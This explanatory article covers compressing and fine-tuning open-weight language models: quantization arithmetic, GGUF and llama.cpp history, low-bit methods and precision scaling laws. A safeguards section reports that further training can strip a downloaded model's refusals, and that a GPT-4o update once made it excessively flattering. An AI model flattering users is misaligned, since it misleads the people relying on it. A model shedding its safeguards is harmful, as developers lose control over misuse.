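# Compression and fine-tuning of open-weight models by hobbyists, and what they show about the limits of released models

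## Released weights, and how their users change them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights, the numbers that determine what it does, can be downloaded by anyone. People can then run the model without the developer's servers, shrink it to fit on a laptop or phone, and train it further for purposes the developer never planned. Companies and universities do this routinely, and so do hobbyists, people who modify or run models outside the organisation that made them, on hardware they own or rent cheaply. Hobbyists work mostly on language models, which read and write text. Their work helps show how much a model can do on ordinary hardware and how much control a developer keeps over a model after publishing it.

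### What a download contains

A language model is a neural network, made up of many simple calculating units connected in layers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the weights record the strength of each connection between units. A model's size is its number of weights, so a "27B" model has 27 billion. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a 27B model takes up about 54 gigabytes before compression. This uncompressed version is called the full-precision model.

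The model handles text as tokens, which are pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This loop is called inference, or running the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) bases its definition of an open-weight model on inference. The developer must supply the complete weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute those probabilities for any input. A user of a closed model sees only the text it returns.

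Training sets a model's weights. In its first and most expensive stage, pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a model doesn't change the weights, and needs only a machine with enough memory for them and for the KV cache, the model's working memory of the text so far, which grows as the text gets longer. Hardly any hobbyist could pre-train a competitive model, but a great many can run one, and some can do modest further training.

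Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or may continue with a list of similar questions. In post-training, developers train the base model on requests paired with good replies and reward the outputs they prefer. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind people use in a chat window.

Models also differ in how many of their weights they use for each token. A dense model uses all of them. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network is divided into sub-networks called experts, and a routing component selects a few of them for each token. For example, according to the Hugging Face page *Qwen3.6 35B A3B GGUF*, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token, which passes through eight of the model's 256 experts plus one that all tokens share. This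 reduces calculation and makes the model fast for its size, but it doesn't help home users who are short of memory, because the machine still has to store all 35 billion weights.

### Open weights and open source

People often call these models open source, usually wrongly. Bengio and colleagues reserve that term for models released with more than their weights, such as training code and data, under a licence that lets users freely modify and share them. The exact boundary is disputed. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, also has one for AI. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) points out that this definition requires only "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data, not the data itself. Meta's Llama 2 does not meet even that standard. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes models that are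 open throughout. Companies use the term more loosely. Alibaba Cloud, for example, describes Qwen3.6-27B as "fully open-source" in the same announcement in which it offers "open weights".

Hobbyists also disagree about what counts as an open model. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Some members, whom the researchers call purists, wanted to be able to rebuild a model from its data and code. Others insisted on the exact terms of software licences. The pragmatists cared about what they could do with a release. One of them called the source of a language model "economically useless" because almost nobody could afford to retrain the model from it.

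The pragmatists have a point about modifying models, since the weights and the code to run them are enough for every technique described below. The missing training data matters more when someone wants to judge the result. Without it, outsiders cannot rule out that a model was trained on questions from a public test, and the same doubt applies to its derivatives.

### Five ways to change a model

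A derivative model is a published model that someone has made from another's weights. The commonest ways of changing a model are these.

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of 16. This makes the model smaller but the weights slightly less accurate. Because the file also holds scaling factors and other data, the fair measure of compression is effective bits per weight, which is the file's total size in bits divided by the number of weights.

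Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, such as legal drafts, medical notes or text in a minority language. It changes the model's weights but uses a tiny fraction of the data and computing that pre-training took.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the user trains while the original weights stay fixed. Hobbyists usually use LoRA adapters. The user can share the adapter alone, as a small file, with anyone who already has the model.

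Merging combines the weights of two or more related models into one, for instance by averaging them. Simple forms need no training, so people without powerful graphics cards can try it.

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who needed as few as 1,000 examples. The teacher can be a closed model, because distillation does not require access to its weights.

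Users combine these techniques. One person fine-tunes a model, a second quantizes the result, and a third merges it with another, so the model on a hobbyist's laptop may be several modifications removed from anything the original developer tested.

### From Llama to GGUF

The hobby in its present form dates from early 2023. On 24 February, Meta announced a family of base models called LLaMA, later written Llama, in sizes from 7B to 65B. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) set out a non-commercial licence and said the company would grant access to researchers case by case. About a week later, on 3 March, someone uploaded the weights as a torrent, a file that users pass directly to one another, and the link spread from the message board 4chan. Meta filed takedown requests, and Hugging Face and GitHub complied, but copies were already circulating.

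People who had the weights still needed NVIDIA graphics processors to run them with Meta's code, as Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, recalls. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program in C and C++ that could run the models on an ordinary processor. Gerganov wrote in his notes that the main goal was to run the model on a MacBook with 4-bit quantization, and that he had written the program in an evening and had "no idea if it works correctly". Willison used it to run the 7B model on a laptop one night and the 13B model the next morning.

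Gerganov's early file format left the details of each model's design to the program, so adding support for a new kind of model tended to break the files people already had. In August 2023 the llama.cpp project replaced it with GGUF, which keeps the weights, the tokenizer and a description of the model in a single file. Lee and colleagues found that forum members supported the new format because they were tired of the breakages. Most people who share quantized models for home use now use GGUF, and Hugging Face's *GGUF* documentation credits the format's quantized types with making large models feasible on local machines.

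Most of that sharing happens on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets online. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025. Gerganov's team joined the company in February 2026. Llama has become less prominent. Meta last released a Llama model in April 2025, and members of the forum that still carries its name now discuss any model they can run. According to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research, Alibaba's Qwen models have become the largest source of derivatives.

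### Who does the work now

Individuals still make up much of the community. Lee and colleagues found that forum members wanted privacy, a model that would not change without notice, freedom to experiment without paying for each use, and fewer refusals. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. Another estimated that a new Apple computer would have to run at full load for six years before it became cheaper than OpenAI's service. Both estimates could be right, since only the second counts the price of the hardware.

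The volunteers also divide the work without anyone directing them. When one member posted a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but lacked the means to train larger versions, others donated computing power, trained it at 7B, 13B and 30B parameters, and shared quantized copies. Another member, unhappy with the instability of llama.cpp, started a variant called KoboldCpp.

Several of the most visible results with released weights, however, come from organisations rather than hobbyists. PrismML, a start-up that grew out of a team at Caltech and is backed by Khosla Ventures, Google and Samsung, released Bonsai 27B in July 2026. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* describes how the company compressed Qwen3.6-27B from roughly 54 GB to 3.9 GB, small enough to fit on an iPhone 17 Pro.

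Laboratories have also begun to compress their own models. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, offers an 8-bit build of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B alongside the full one. Google simulates quantization during training for its Gemma 4 models, so that the weights adapt to the loss of precision. In *Gemma 4 QAT models*, Google announced ready-made GGUF files for llama.cpp and a phone version of the smallest model that needs about 1 GB of memory.

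In April 2026 Willison (2026) tried Qwen3.6-27B, a dense model that Alibaba said beat its earlier mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on the main coding benchmarks. The older model is an 807 GB download, and the newer one is 55.6 GB. Willison ran a 16.8 GB GGUF file, at just under five effective bits per weight, from Unsloth, a Hugging Face account that specialises in quantized builds. Most of the reduction in size, a factor of more than 14, came from Alibaba training a better small model, and quantization added a further factor of about three. Claims that hobbyists have squeezed a flagship model onto a laptop often don't separate these two contributions.

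The word "laptop" can also mislead. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) calls 27B an excellent size for a reasonably well-equipped laptop, but one of the two machines used in the test had 128 GB of memory, far more than most people have.

### Where safeguards are stored

Safeguards are behaviour that developers train into a model so that it declines harmful requests. A company that serves a model from its own computers can add further protections, such as filters on requests and replies, customer identity checks, and monitoring for misuse. None of these applies to a downloaded copy. A developer can publish a filter together with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that disabling it is trivial for anyone who has the model.

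A downloaded model includes the safeguards it was trained with, but anyone who can edit its weights can alter them, on purpose or by accident. This is because post-training produces the tendency to refuse by adjusting the same weights that hold the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry. Casper and colleagues list harmless-looking fine-tuning among the changes that have brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released. They conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can aim only to make removing them laborious. Quantization slightly changes nearly every weight, so its effect on safeguards needs to be measured.

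A developer also cannot repair a released model as it can a hosted service. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o, a closed model, excessively flattering, and restored the previous version for everyone. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the weights that August. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a real obstacle to casual misuse, but not to determined users who have kept a copy or can find one elsewhere.

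### Two senses of "limits"

The word "limits" therefore has two meanings for released models, and evidence about one settles little about the other.

The first kind of limit is practical and concerns what released weights can do on hardware people own. It depends on memory, speed, the errors that compression introduces, and the gap between the best open and closed models. The evidence, which varies a good deal in strength, includes mathematical results on compression, individual demonstrations, benchmark tests, fine-tuning trials, and repository and forum records. A video of a 27B model answering questions on a phone proves that the model fits, but not that its answers are as good as the original's. Benchmarks test this directly, but the scores often come from whoever compressed the model, as PrismML's do. Forum records show what people do unprompted, but they are biased towards busy threads.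 Lee and colleagues sampled the most-discussed posts, and their data stop in January 2025.

The second meaning concerns control, or what a developer can still prevent, correct or observe after releasing the weights. The evidence includes safety tests before and after compression or fine-tuning, experiments on protections meant to survive modification, and reports of use and misuse. Experiments can show how much effort it takes to defeat a protection, but not how many people will make that effort. Reports of use and misuse fill that gap poorly, because nobody can monitor copies on private machines and the known cases are only those that somebody happened to notice.

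How much the loss of control matters depends partly on how capable the models are in practice. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of releasing models too weak to be dangerous may outweigh the added risk. Members of r/LocalLLaMA tended to dismiss the risk altogether, arguing that bad actors will exist whatever anyone publishes. That argument is easier to defend when a model running on a laptop can barely hold a conversation than when it can do skilled work.

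## How compression works, and what theory says about its limits

Home users compress models because a model must fit in a machine's memory to run at a useful speed, and once it fits, its size largely determines how fast it generates text. Simple arithmetic is enough to estimate whether a model will fit and how fast it will run. Predicting how much quality it loses as its weights are compressed is harder, and theory gives only partial answers.

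### How much memory a model needs

A model's size in bytes is its number of weights multiplied by the effective bits per weight, divided by the eight bits in a byte:

size = weights × effective bits per weight ÷ 8

A 27B model takes 54 GB at 16 bits per weight. At exactly 4 bits, it would take 27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 billion bytes, or 13.5 GB. At 1.71 bits it would take about 5.8 GB, and at 1.125 bits about 3.8 GB. PrismML's two compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B use these last two bit counts. PrismML gives their sizes as 5.9 and 3.9 GB, slightly more because the language part of the model has about 27.3 billion weights.

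Real "4-bit" files are well above 13.5 GB. PrismML's page for one of those versions, *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, lists a popular 4-bit build of Qwen3.6-27B at 17.6 GB, or 5.2 effective bits per weight. Part of the excess comes from storing scaling factors for every small group of weights, and the rest comes from keeping the more sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. According to Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B*, a summary of PrismML's white paper, builds labeled with a lower bit count keep parts such as the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) at 4 to 8 bits. The gap is proportionally wider in smaller builds. A "2-bit" build of the same model averages 2.8 bits per weight and takes 9.4 GB.

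A model can use only part of a phone's memory. On an iPhone with 12 GB, one app can use about 6 GB, according to PrismML, and the model's weights share that with everything else the app keeps in memory, mainly the KV cache.

### The KV cache

For each token it processes, an attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model consults when it processes later tokens. The software keeps these lists so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The memory they take is:

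cache size = 2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 is for the key and the value. Heads are parallel units within an attention layer. In many models, several heads share one set of keys and values, which keeps the number of KV heads small, and therefore the cache too.

Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers, but only 16 of them keep a cache that grows with the text. The others use linear attention, which condenses the earlier text into a record of fixed size. Neurohive reports that the cache takes 64 KiB (65,536 bytes) per token at 16 bits per number, which works out to 1,024 numbers for each key or value in each layer. At the model's maximum of about 262,000 tokens, the cache takes 17.2 GB. If all 64 layers kept such a cache, the total would be 69 GB, more than the full-precision weights.

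PrismML's measurements agree with the formula. Its 7.15 GB ternary build used a peak of 8.4 GB of memory with about 4,000 tokens of text and 14.7 GB with 100,000. The formula gives a cache size of 6.6 GB for 100,000 tokens, which leaves about 1 GB for intermediate results and buffers. Software can quantize the cache too, and storing it at 4 bits reduced the 100,000-token peak to 10.1 GB. On the iPhone, 3.9 GB of weights and a similar 1 GB of overhead would leave roughly 1 GB for the cache, enough for about 15,000 tokens at 16 bits or 60,000 at 4 bits.

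### Why smaller models write faster

To produce a token, a dense model multiplies numbers by nearly every weight it has. The processor therefore has to fetch almost the whole file from memory for each token, and it does only two arithmetic operations per weight once the weight arrives. Fetching usually takes longer than calculating, which gives a simple upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

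Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) gives 76.8 GB per second for the A19 Pro, the chip in the iPhone 17 Pro. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) works out that a phone of this kind can produce at most 19 tokens per second from an 8B model at 4 bits. The same division for Qwen3.6-27B gives these ceilings:

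| Build | Effective bits | Size | Ceiling at 76.8 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 16 | 54 GB | 1.4 tokens/s |
| "4-bit" | 5.2 | 17.6 GB | 4.4 tokens/s |
| Ternary Bonsai, as stored | 2.125 | 7.2 GB | 10.7 tokens/s |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 1.125 | 3.9 GB | 19.7 tokens/s |

Only the last build fits in the phone's memory. PrismML reports 11 tokens per second for it on an iPhone 17 Pro, a little over half the ceiling. Real speeds always fall short of the ceiling because the formula leaves out the time spent reading the KV cache, computing attention and coordinating the work. Going from 16 bits to 4 raises the ceiling fourfold on the same hardware. New chips raise it slowly. Apple (2026) announced 50 percent more bandwidth for the A20 Pro in the iPhone 18 Pro, which implies about 115 GB per second and a ceiling near 30 tokens per second for the phone-sized build.

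In phone tests by Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, a model sped up about as much as its file shrank. *A practical guide to LLM quantization on Arm Mobile CPUs* (Crouch, 2026) reports results for Google's Gemma-4-E2B on a single processor thread. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights cut the file from 4.6 to 3.2 GB, a factor of 1.44, and raised the speed from 12.9 to 19.2 tokens per second, a factor of 1.48. The time per token did not halve because the file size did not. Crouch's comparisons with 16 bits are less useful, because the "16-bit" file for the smaller Gemma-3-1B is 3.7 GB, which is nearly four bytes per weight instead of two.

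The rule stops working when memory bandwidth isn't the bottleneck. *LazyWeights* (2026), a paper on running models on small devices, gives a fuller formula for the time per token:

time ≈ max(bytes in memory ÷ memory bandwidth, arithmetic time) + bytes in storage ÷ storage bandwidth

A smaller file saves little time if the arithmetic takes longer than fetching the weights, as happened on one of the paper's two test boards. The gain can also be small on very fast hardware. On an H100, a data-centre processor with very fast memory, PrismML measured 98 tokens per second for the ternary build and 105 for the 1-bit build, although the 1-bit build is barely half the size. Fixed delays in starting each calculation had become the main limit on speed. Packing the weights more tightly can also be counterproductive. When *LazyWeights* tested Huffman coding, which gives common values shorter codes, decoding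 in software took up 54–69% of the time per token.

If a model doesn't fit in memory, part of it has to be read from storage, which is much slower. *Lever* (2026) puts the effective speed of phone flash storage at about 5 GB per second, roughly a fifteenth of the memory's. If a phone held 6 GB of the 17.6 GB build in memory and fetched the other 11.6 GB from flash for every token, each token would take more than two seconds. Generation therefore slows gradually as a model grows, then sharply once the model no longer fits in memory.

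Two techniques reduce how much data must be read from memory for each token. A mixture-of-experts model reads only the experts it selects. At 4.5 bits per weight, the 3 billion weights that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses for each token take up 1.7 GB, which limits the A19 Pro to 45 tokens per second, but the whole model still takes about 20 GB. Android Authority reports Qualcomm's claim that its newest phone chip can run mixture-of-experts models with up to 30 billion weights, and tbreak adds that about 3 billion are active at a time. Even at 4 bits each, 30 billion weights take 15 GB, more memory than most phones have, so software would probably have to keep many experts in flash storage and fetch them when needed. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass through its weights, which doesn't change the quality of the output. This made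 PrismML's ternary model 1.34 times faster on an H100, but it didn't yet help on Apple laptops, where PrismML leaves it off by default.

When processing a prompt, the model can handle many tokens each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic limits its speed rather than memory reads. On a laptop with Apple's M5 Pro chip, PrismML's ternary build processed a prompt at 393 tokens per second and generated text at 26. Quantization therefore helps more with generating long answers than with processing long documents.

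### Rounding a block of weights

The quantization that hobbyists use is mostly careful rounding. Software divides each layer's weights into small blocks, gives each block its own scale, and stores every weight as a small integer. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, a comparison of llama.cpp's formats, sets out the general rule. For a weight w, a scale s and an offset z:

stored integer: q = round(w ÷ s) + z, limited to the allowed range

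reconstructed weight: ŵ = s × (q − z)

Q4_0, llama.cpp's simplest 4-bit format, stores weights in blocks of 32, as integers from −8 to 7 with no offset. Suppose a block had only four weights: 0.12, −0.33, 0.07 and 0.70. Dividing the largest weight, 0.70, by 7, the largest integer available, gives a scale of 0.10. (llama.cpp chooses the scale slightly differently so that it can also use −8.) The software divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result. When the model runs, the software multiplies the integers by the scale.

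| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored integer | Reconstructed weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | −0.03 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

The original weights 0.12 and 0.07 are now the same number, and the difference between them can't be recovered from the file. A real block holds 32 four-bit integers and one 16-bit scale, or 144 bits for 32 weights. That is 4.5 bits per weight, which is the first reason "4-bit" files use more than 4 bits per weight.

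An unusually large weight reduces the precision of the other weights in its block, so small blocks limit the damage. If the last weight were 2.80 instead of 0.70, the scale would have to be 0.40, and both 0.12 and 0.07 would round to zero. Halving the block size would confine the loss to fewer weights, but it would add another half a bit per weight to Q4_0.

An offset helps when a block's weights aren't centred on zero. For the weights 0.20, 0.31, 0.45 and 0.65, the scale without an offset is 0.65 ÷ 7, or about 0.093, and the negative integers go unused. The Q4_1 format also stores the block's smallest weight and spreads 16 levels between it and the largest. The step falls to 0.45 ÷ 15 = 0.03, the integers are 0, 4, 8 and 15, and the reconstructed weights are 0.20, 0.32, 0.44 and 0.65. The largest error is 0.01, compared with about 0.03 without the offset. Storing a second 16-bit number for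 every 32 weights brings the total to 5 bits per weight.

### How much error each bit removes

If neighbouring levels are Δ apart, rounding moves a weight by at most Δ/2 in either direction. A standard approximation assumes that every error e in that range is equally likely. The average error is then zero, and the average squared error, or variance, is the integral of e² from −Δ/2 to Δ/2, divided by Δ. The integral is Δ³/12, so the variance is Δ²/12. For the first block above, with Δ = 0.10, this predicts a typical error of about 0.029, which is close to the errors in the table.

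With b bits there are 2^b levels. If they cover the range from −a to a, the step is Δ = 2a ÷ (2^b − 1). An extra bit roughly doubles the number of levels and halves the step, which cuts the variance of the rounding error to about a quarter. This is the source of the rule that each bit changes the variance by a factor of four. At low precision the factor is larger because of the −1 in the formula. Dropping from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the variance by 4.6, from 3 to 2 by 5.4, and from 2 to 1 by 9.

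The quality of a model's predictions roughly follows the same rule, at least down to 4 bits. The hobbyist *GGUF quantization guide* reports that the perplexity of a 7B model rises by 0.080 with Q5_0 and 0.250 with Q4_0, a factor of 3.1. With Q5_1 and Q4_1 it rises by 0.042 and 0.185, a factor of 4.4. One reason to expect this is that training leaves a model near a low point of its error, where the harm from small changes in the weights grows with the square of their size. But Kurt calls the variance formula only a first-order guide. It assumes that no weights fall outside the range and that all errors matter equally, while the better quantization methods work by exploiting the fact that some errors matter more than others.

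### K-quants, importance matrices, GPTQ and AWQ

K-quants are llama.cpp's newer family of formats, and most of the files hobbyists download use them. They save space by quantizing the scales as well as the weights. A K-quant groups 256 weights into a super-block and divides that into smaller blocks, each with its own quantized scale. In the basic 4-bit version, Q4_K, a super-block contains eight blocks of 32 weights. Each block has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, and two 16-bit numbers shared by the whole super-block convert these to real values. The weights take 1,024 bits, the blocks' scales and minimums take 96, and the two shared numbers take 32, for a total of 1,152 bits, or 4.5 per weight. Q4_1, which also stores a scale and a minimum for every block, needs 5 bits per weight.

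The letters S, M and L at the end of a name such as Q4_K_M stand for small, medium and large, and the larger versions keep more of the network at higher precision. These names can also mislead. Kurt estimates Q3_K_L at about 3.6 effective bits, but reports in the same paper that it shrank Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 73.1% from 16 bits. That works out to 4.3 bits, so on that model the largest "3-bit" file is bigger than a true 4-bit file would be.

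An importance matrix is an estimate of how much errors in different weights affect the model's output. Each weight multiplies an input, so an error in the weight has a larger effect when the input is large, and some inputs are consistently larger than others. The person making the file first runs sample text through the full-precision model and records the average squared size of each input. The software then chooses scales and integers to minimise the squared errors, weighted by those averages.

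In the first example block, suppose the input to the third weight, 0.07, is usually ten times as large as the others, so its squared error counts 100 times as much. With the scale of 0.10, the plain sum of squared errors is 0.0022 and the weighted sum is 0.091. Reducing the scale to 0.09 raises the plain sum to 0.0071, because 0.70 is now out of range and becomes 0.63. But the important weight's error falls from 0.03 to 0.02, and the weighted sum roughly halves, to 0.047. The drawback is that the result depends on the sample text, since inputs that are small in English prose may be large in computer code or Swahili. Importance matrices help most at 3 bits and below. The *GGUF quantization guide* says that llama.cpp's I-quants, which replace evenly spaced levels with lookup tables to reach 2 or 3 bits, need one for good results.

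GPTQ and AWQ, two methods from academic research, use sample text in other ways. *GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues, 2026) describes GPTQ as minimising the error in each layer's output, using second-order information about how the weights' errors combine. GPTQ rounds the weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. For example, if two inputs always rise and fall together and rounding has raised the first one's weight by 0.03, GPTQ can lower the second one's weight by 0.03 and leave the output almost unchanged. AWQ uses the size of the inputs to find the small share of weights that matter most. It multiplies these weights by a constant before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same constant, which makes the rounding error smaller relative to the weight.

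All these methods round each weight to one of a few levels, and Dadgarnia and colleagues say such methods hit an "error wall" at around 3 to 4 bits. Vector methods such as QTIP and AQLM compress further by encoding several weights together, for instance by storing a reference to an entry in a list of common patterns. They are harder to program, and the extra decoding cancels much of the speedup expected from the smaller file.

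*GSQ* tests whether the wall is fundamental to simple rounding. The method gives each weight a trainable score for every level it could take, and starts the weight as a blend of those levels. It adjusts the scores and the scales together to preserve each layer's output, then gradually forces each weight to settle on one level. At 2 bits, the result trailed QTIP by only 1.3 points on an 8B model and 1.7 on a 70B model. Applied to an existing 2-bit K-quant of Qwen3-8B, the method raised the average on three hard tests from 50.0 to 56.3 without changing the file format. A good part of the wall therefore came from poor rounding choices, and hobbyists may get better files from the same number of bits.

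### Binary and ternary weights

PrismML's formats use fewer than 2 bits per weight. In the binary version, each weight is either −1 or +1, multiplied by a 16-bit scale that it shares with 127 other weights, so it takes 1 + 16/128 = 1.125 bits. The ternary version also allows 0, which lets the model switch a connection off. A choice among three values carries log₂(3), or about 1.585, bits of information, which comes to about 1.71 bits per weight with the scale.

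Computers don't store fractions of a bit, so the ternary file on PrismML's page uses 2 bits for each weight and leaves one of the four possible values unused. That makes 2.125 bits per weight and a file of 7.2 GB, too large for the iPhone, instead of the ideal 5.9 GB. Tighter packing is possible, since five ternary values have 3⁵ = 243 combinations and a byte can hold 256, but the software then has to unpack them. Apple's MLX software uses two 16-bit numbers per group where llama.cpp uses one, which raises the size of a binary weight from 1.125 to 1.25 bits. PrismML's *Bonsai 8B mlx 1bit* lists the company's 8B model at 1.28 GB in the MLX format, compared with about 1.15 GB in GGUF.

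Plain rounding fails at this level because the errors are too large. The best binary version of the example block uses a scale of 0.305, the average size of its weights. The weights 0.07 and 0.70 both become 0.305, which is more than four times the first and less than half the second. The sum of squared errors is 0.246, over 100 times the 4-bit figure and 40% of the sum of the squared weights. The best ternary version sets the two smallest weights to zero and the others to ±0.515, which reduces the sum of squared errors to 0.088. For large numbers of weights with a bell-shaped distribution, the squared errors add up to about 36% of the sum of the squared weights with the best binary rounding, 19% with ternary and about 1% with 4-bit. Each layer of the network then works on the distorted output of the previous layer.

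Under a theorem from Claude Shannon's information theory, no method of storing weights that follow a bell curve in b bits each can bring the average squared error below 1/4^b of their variance. The minimum error is 0.4% at 4 bits, 6% at 2 bits and 25% at 1 bit. Vector methods can improve on rounding weights individually because even the best such rounding leaves an error of about 12% at 2 bits, about twice the minimum. At 1 bit, the minimum is so high that any copy of the original weights will be poor.

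### Training a model to tolerate low precision

Shannon's limit applies to copying a particular set of weights, so a method can get around it by using different weights instead. Very different sets of weights can make a network behave in much the same way, and quantization-aware training looks for sets that can be rounded with less effect on that behavior.

The software keeps a high-precision master copy of the weights. At each step it rounds them to the allowed values, runs the rounded model on some text and measures the error. Rounding makes it hard to work out how to adjust the master weights. A tiny change to a master weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the slope is zero and doesn't show whether to raise or lower the weight. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which rounds the weights when running the model but ignores the rounding when computing the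 adjustments. Small adjustments accumulate in the master copy until a weight crosses a threshold and rounds to a different value, and the other weights adapt to the change. At the end the developer discards the master copy.

The training target often comes from distillation, in which the low-bit student learns to match the probabilities that the full-precision original gives to every possible next token. These probabilities give the student much more information than the one token that actually came next, and matching them trains it to behave like the model it is meant to replace.

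Some developers train in low precision from the start, as Microsoft Research did with BitNet, which uses ternary weights. Neurohive notes that the largest such models have stayed at around 2 billion weights because each one needs a complete pre-training run. Converting a finished model through further training takes fewer resources but is still beyond most hobbyists. A common training set-up needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight for the master copy, the adjustments and their running averages, or more than 430 GB for a 27B model. Rounding methods need little more than the model and some sample text, so Crouch recommends them to most mobile developers.

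PrismML has only partly disclosed how it converted Qwen3.6-27B. It publishes the finished weights under a permissive licence and describes the format exactly, but the model's page doesn't give the training data, the objective or the amount of computing. PrismML's *Community & Resources* points to a white paper for the "training approach", a phrase that implies more than rounding. It lists code for running the models but none for producing them. The company describes itself as "built on proprietary Caltech intellectual property". Outsiders can test the results, but they have no published program for repeating the conversion on another model.

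One measurement fits the idea that training made the weights robust. According to Neurohive, PrismML compared each model's output probabilities before and after quantizing the KV cache to 4 bits. The Bonsai models' outputs shifted 12 to 15 times less than the full-precision model's when each model processed its own text. PrismML's explanation is that weights already adapted to rounding can also tolerate a rounded cache.

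### Scaling laws for precision

None of this predicts which models will compress well. Scaling laws try to. They are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate a model's error to its size, its training data and, in this case, its precision. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed the best-known one in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), from 465 pre-training runs with models of up to 1.7B weights. For a model that someone quantizes after training, they found that the added error follows roughly this pattern:

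added error ≈ C × (training tokens)^α ÷ (weights)^β × e^(−bits/γ)

C, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The last term falls by a fixed factor with each extra bit, as expected from the variance argument. The first two terms were surprising. When two models had the same number of weights, the one trained on more text lost more when quantized. Past a certain point, further training made the quantized model worse even as the full-precision model kept improving.

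A plausible reason is that a lightly trained model leaves much of its capacity unused, so small errors in its weights do little damage. With more training, the model relies on finer differences between weights, which rounding erases first. If so, the small models that home users run would lose more quality when compressed, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text to make them as good as possible for their size.

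Later tests support the pattern, but one study suggests a different cause. Xu Ouyang and colleagues examined more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) and found that larger models and those trained on less text lost less from quantization. Albert Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues followed the training of open models with up to 32B weights and 15 trillion tokens in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025). They found that the error from quantization grew mainly when developers lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, towards the end of training. The amount of data made little difference by itself. If they are right, developers could make models that compress better by changing how they train them, without using less text. Their evidence comes from models much closer to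 the ones people download, so it deserves more weight than the original formula where the two conflict.

The effect also seems to matter little at the precision most hobbyists choose. In PrismML's tests, the 5.2-bit build of Qwen3.6-27B scored 84.99 and the full-precision model scored 85.07.

Kumar and colleagues' second formula covers models trained in low precision from the start. Such a model performs like a full-precision model with fewer weights, and this effective number of weights falls as the number of bits does. A developer could in principle make up for less precise weights by using more of them, and the best choice for a given memory budget is the combination of precision and size that gives the lowest error.

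File size sets a firmer limit, because a file can't hold more information than its number of bits. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small models on invented biographies in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), and found that a thoroughly trained model could store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, even after quantization to 8 bits. A 27B model at that limit would contain about 54 billion bits of facts. The 1-bit Bonsai file has only about 31 billion bits for everything, including grammar and reasoning, so some of those facts would be lost. Nobody has measured how close Qwen3.6-27B is to the limit. PrismML's own scores for the 1-bit version fell by 10 points on knowledge and 4 on mathematics, as lost facts would predict, but they also fell by 14 on tool use, so lost facts can't be the whole explanation.

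### Pruning

Pruning removes weights instead of storing them in fewer bits. Hobbyists use it less, mainly because scattered gaps save little memory. If someone deletes half the weights of a 4-bit model, the file still has to record which ones are missing, and the simplest way is one extra bit for every original position. The average falls from 4 bits per position to 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3, so the file is only a quarter smaller. The usual programs and chips also gain no speed from irregular zeros, because they are built to multiply full blocks of numbers.

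Removing whole layers saves both memory and time, but it does more damage, and repairing that damage takes further training. In mixture-of-experts models, the experts are a more convenient unit to cut. Dadgarnia and colleagues cite EAC-MoE, a method that drops the experts a model selects least often, although an expert rarely selected on the sample text may be needed for another task. Ternary quantization already includes a form of pruning, because each weight it sets to zero is a removed connection.

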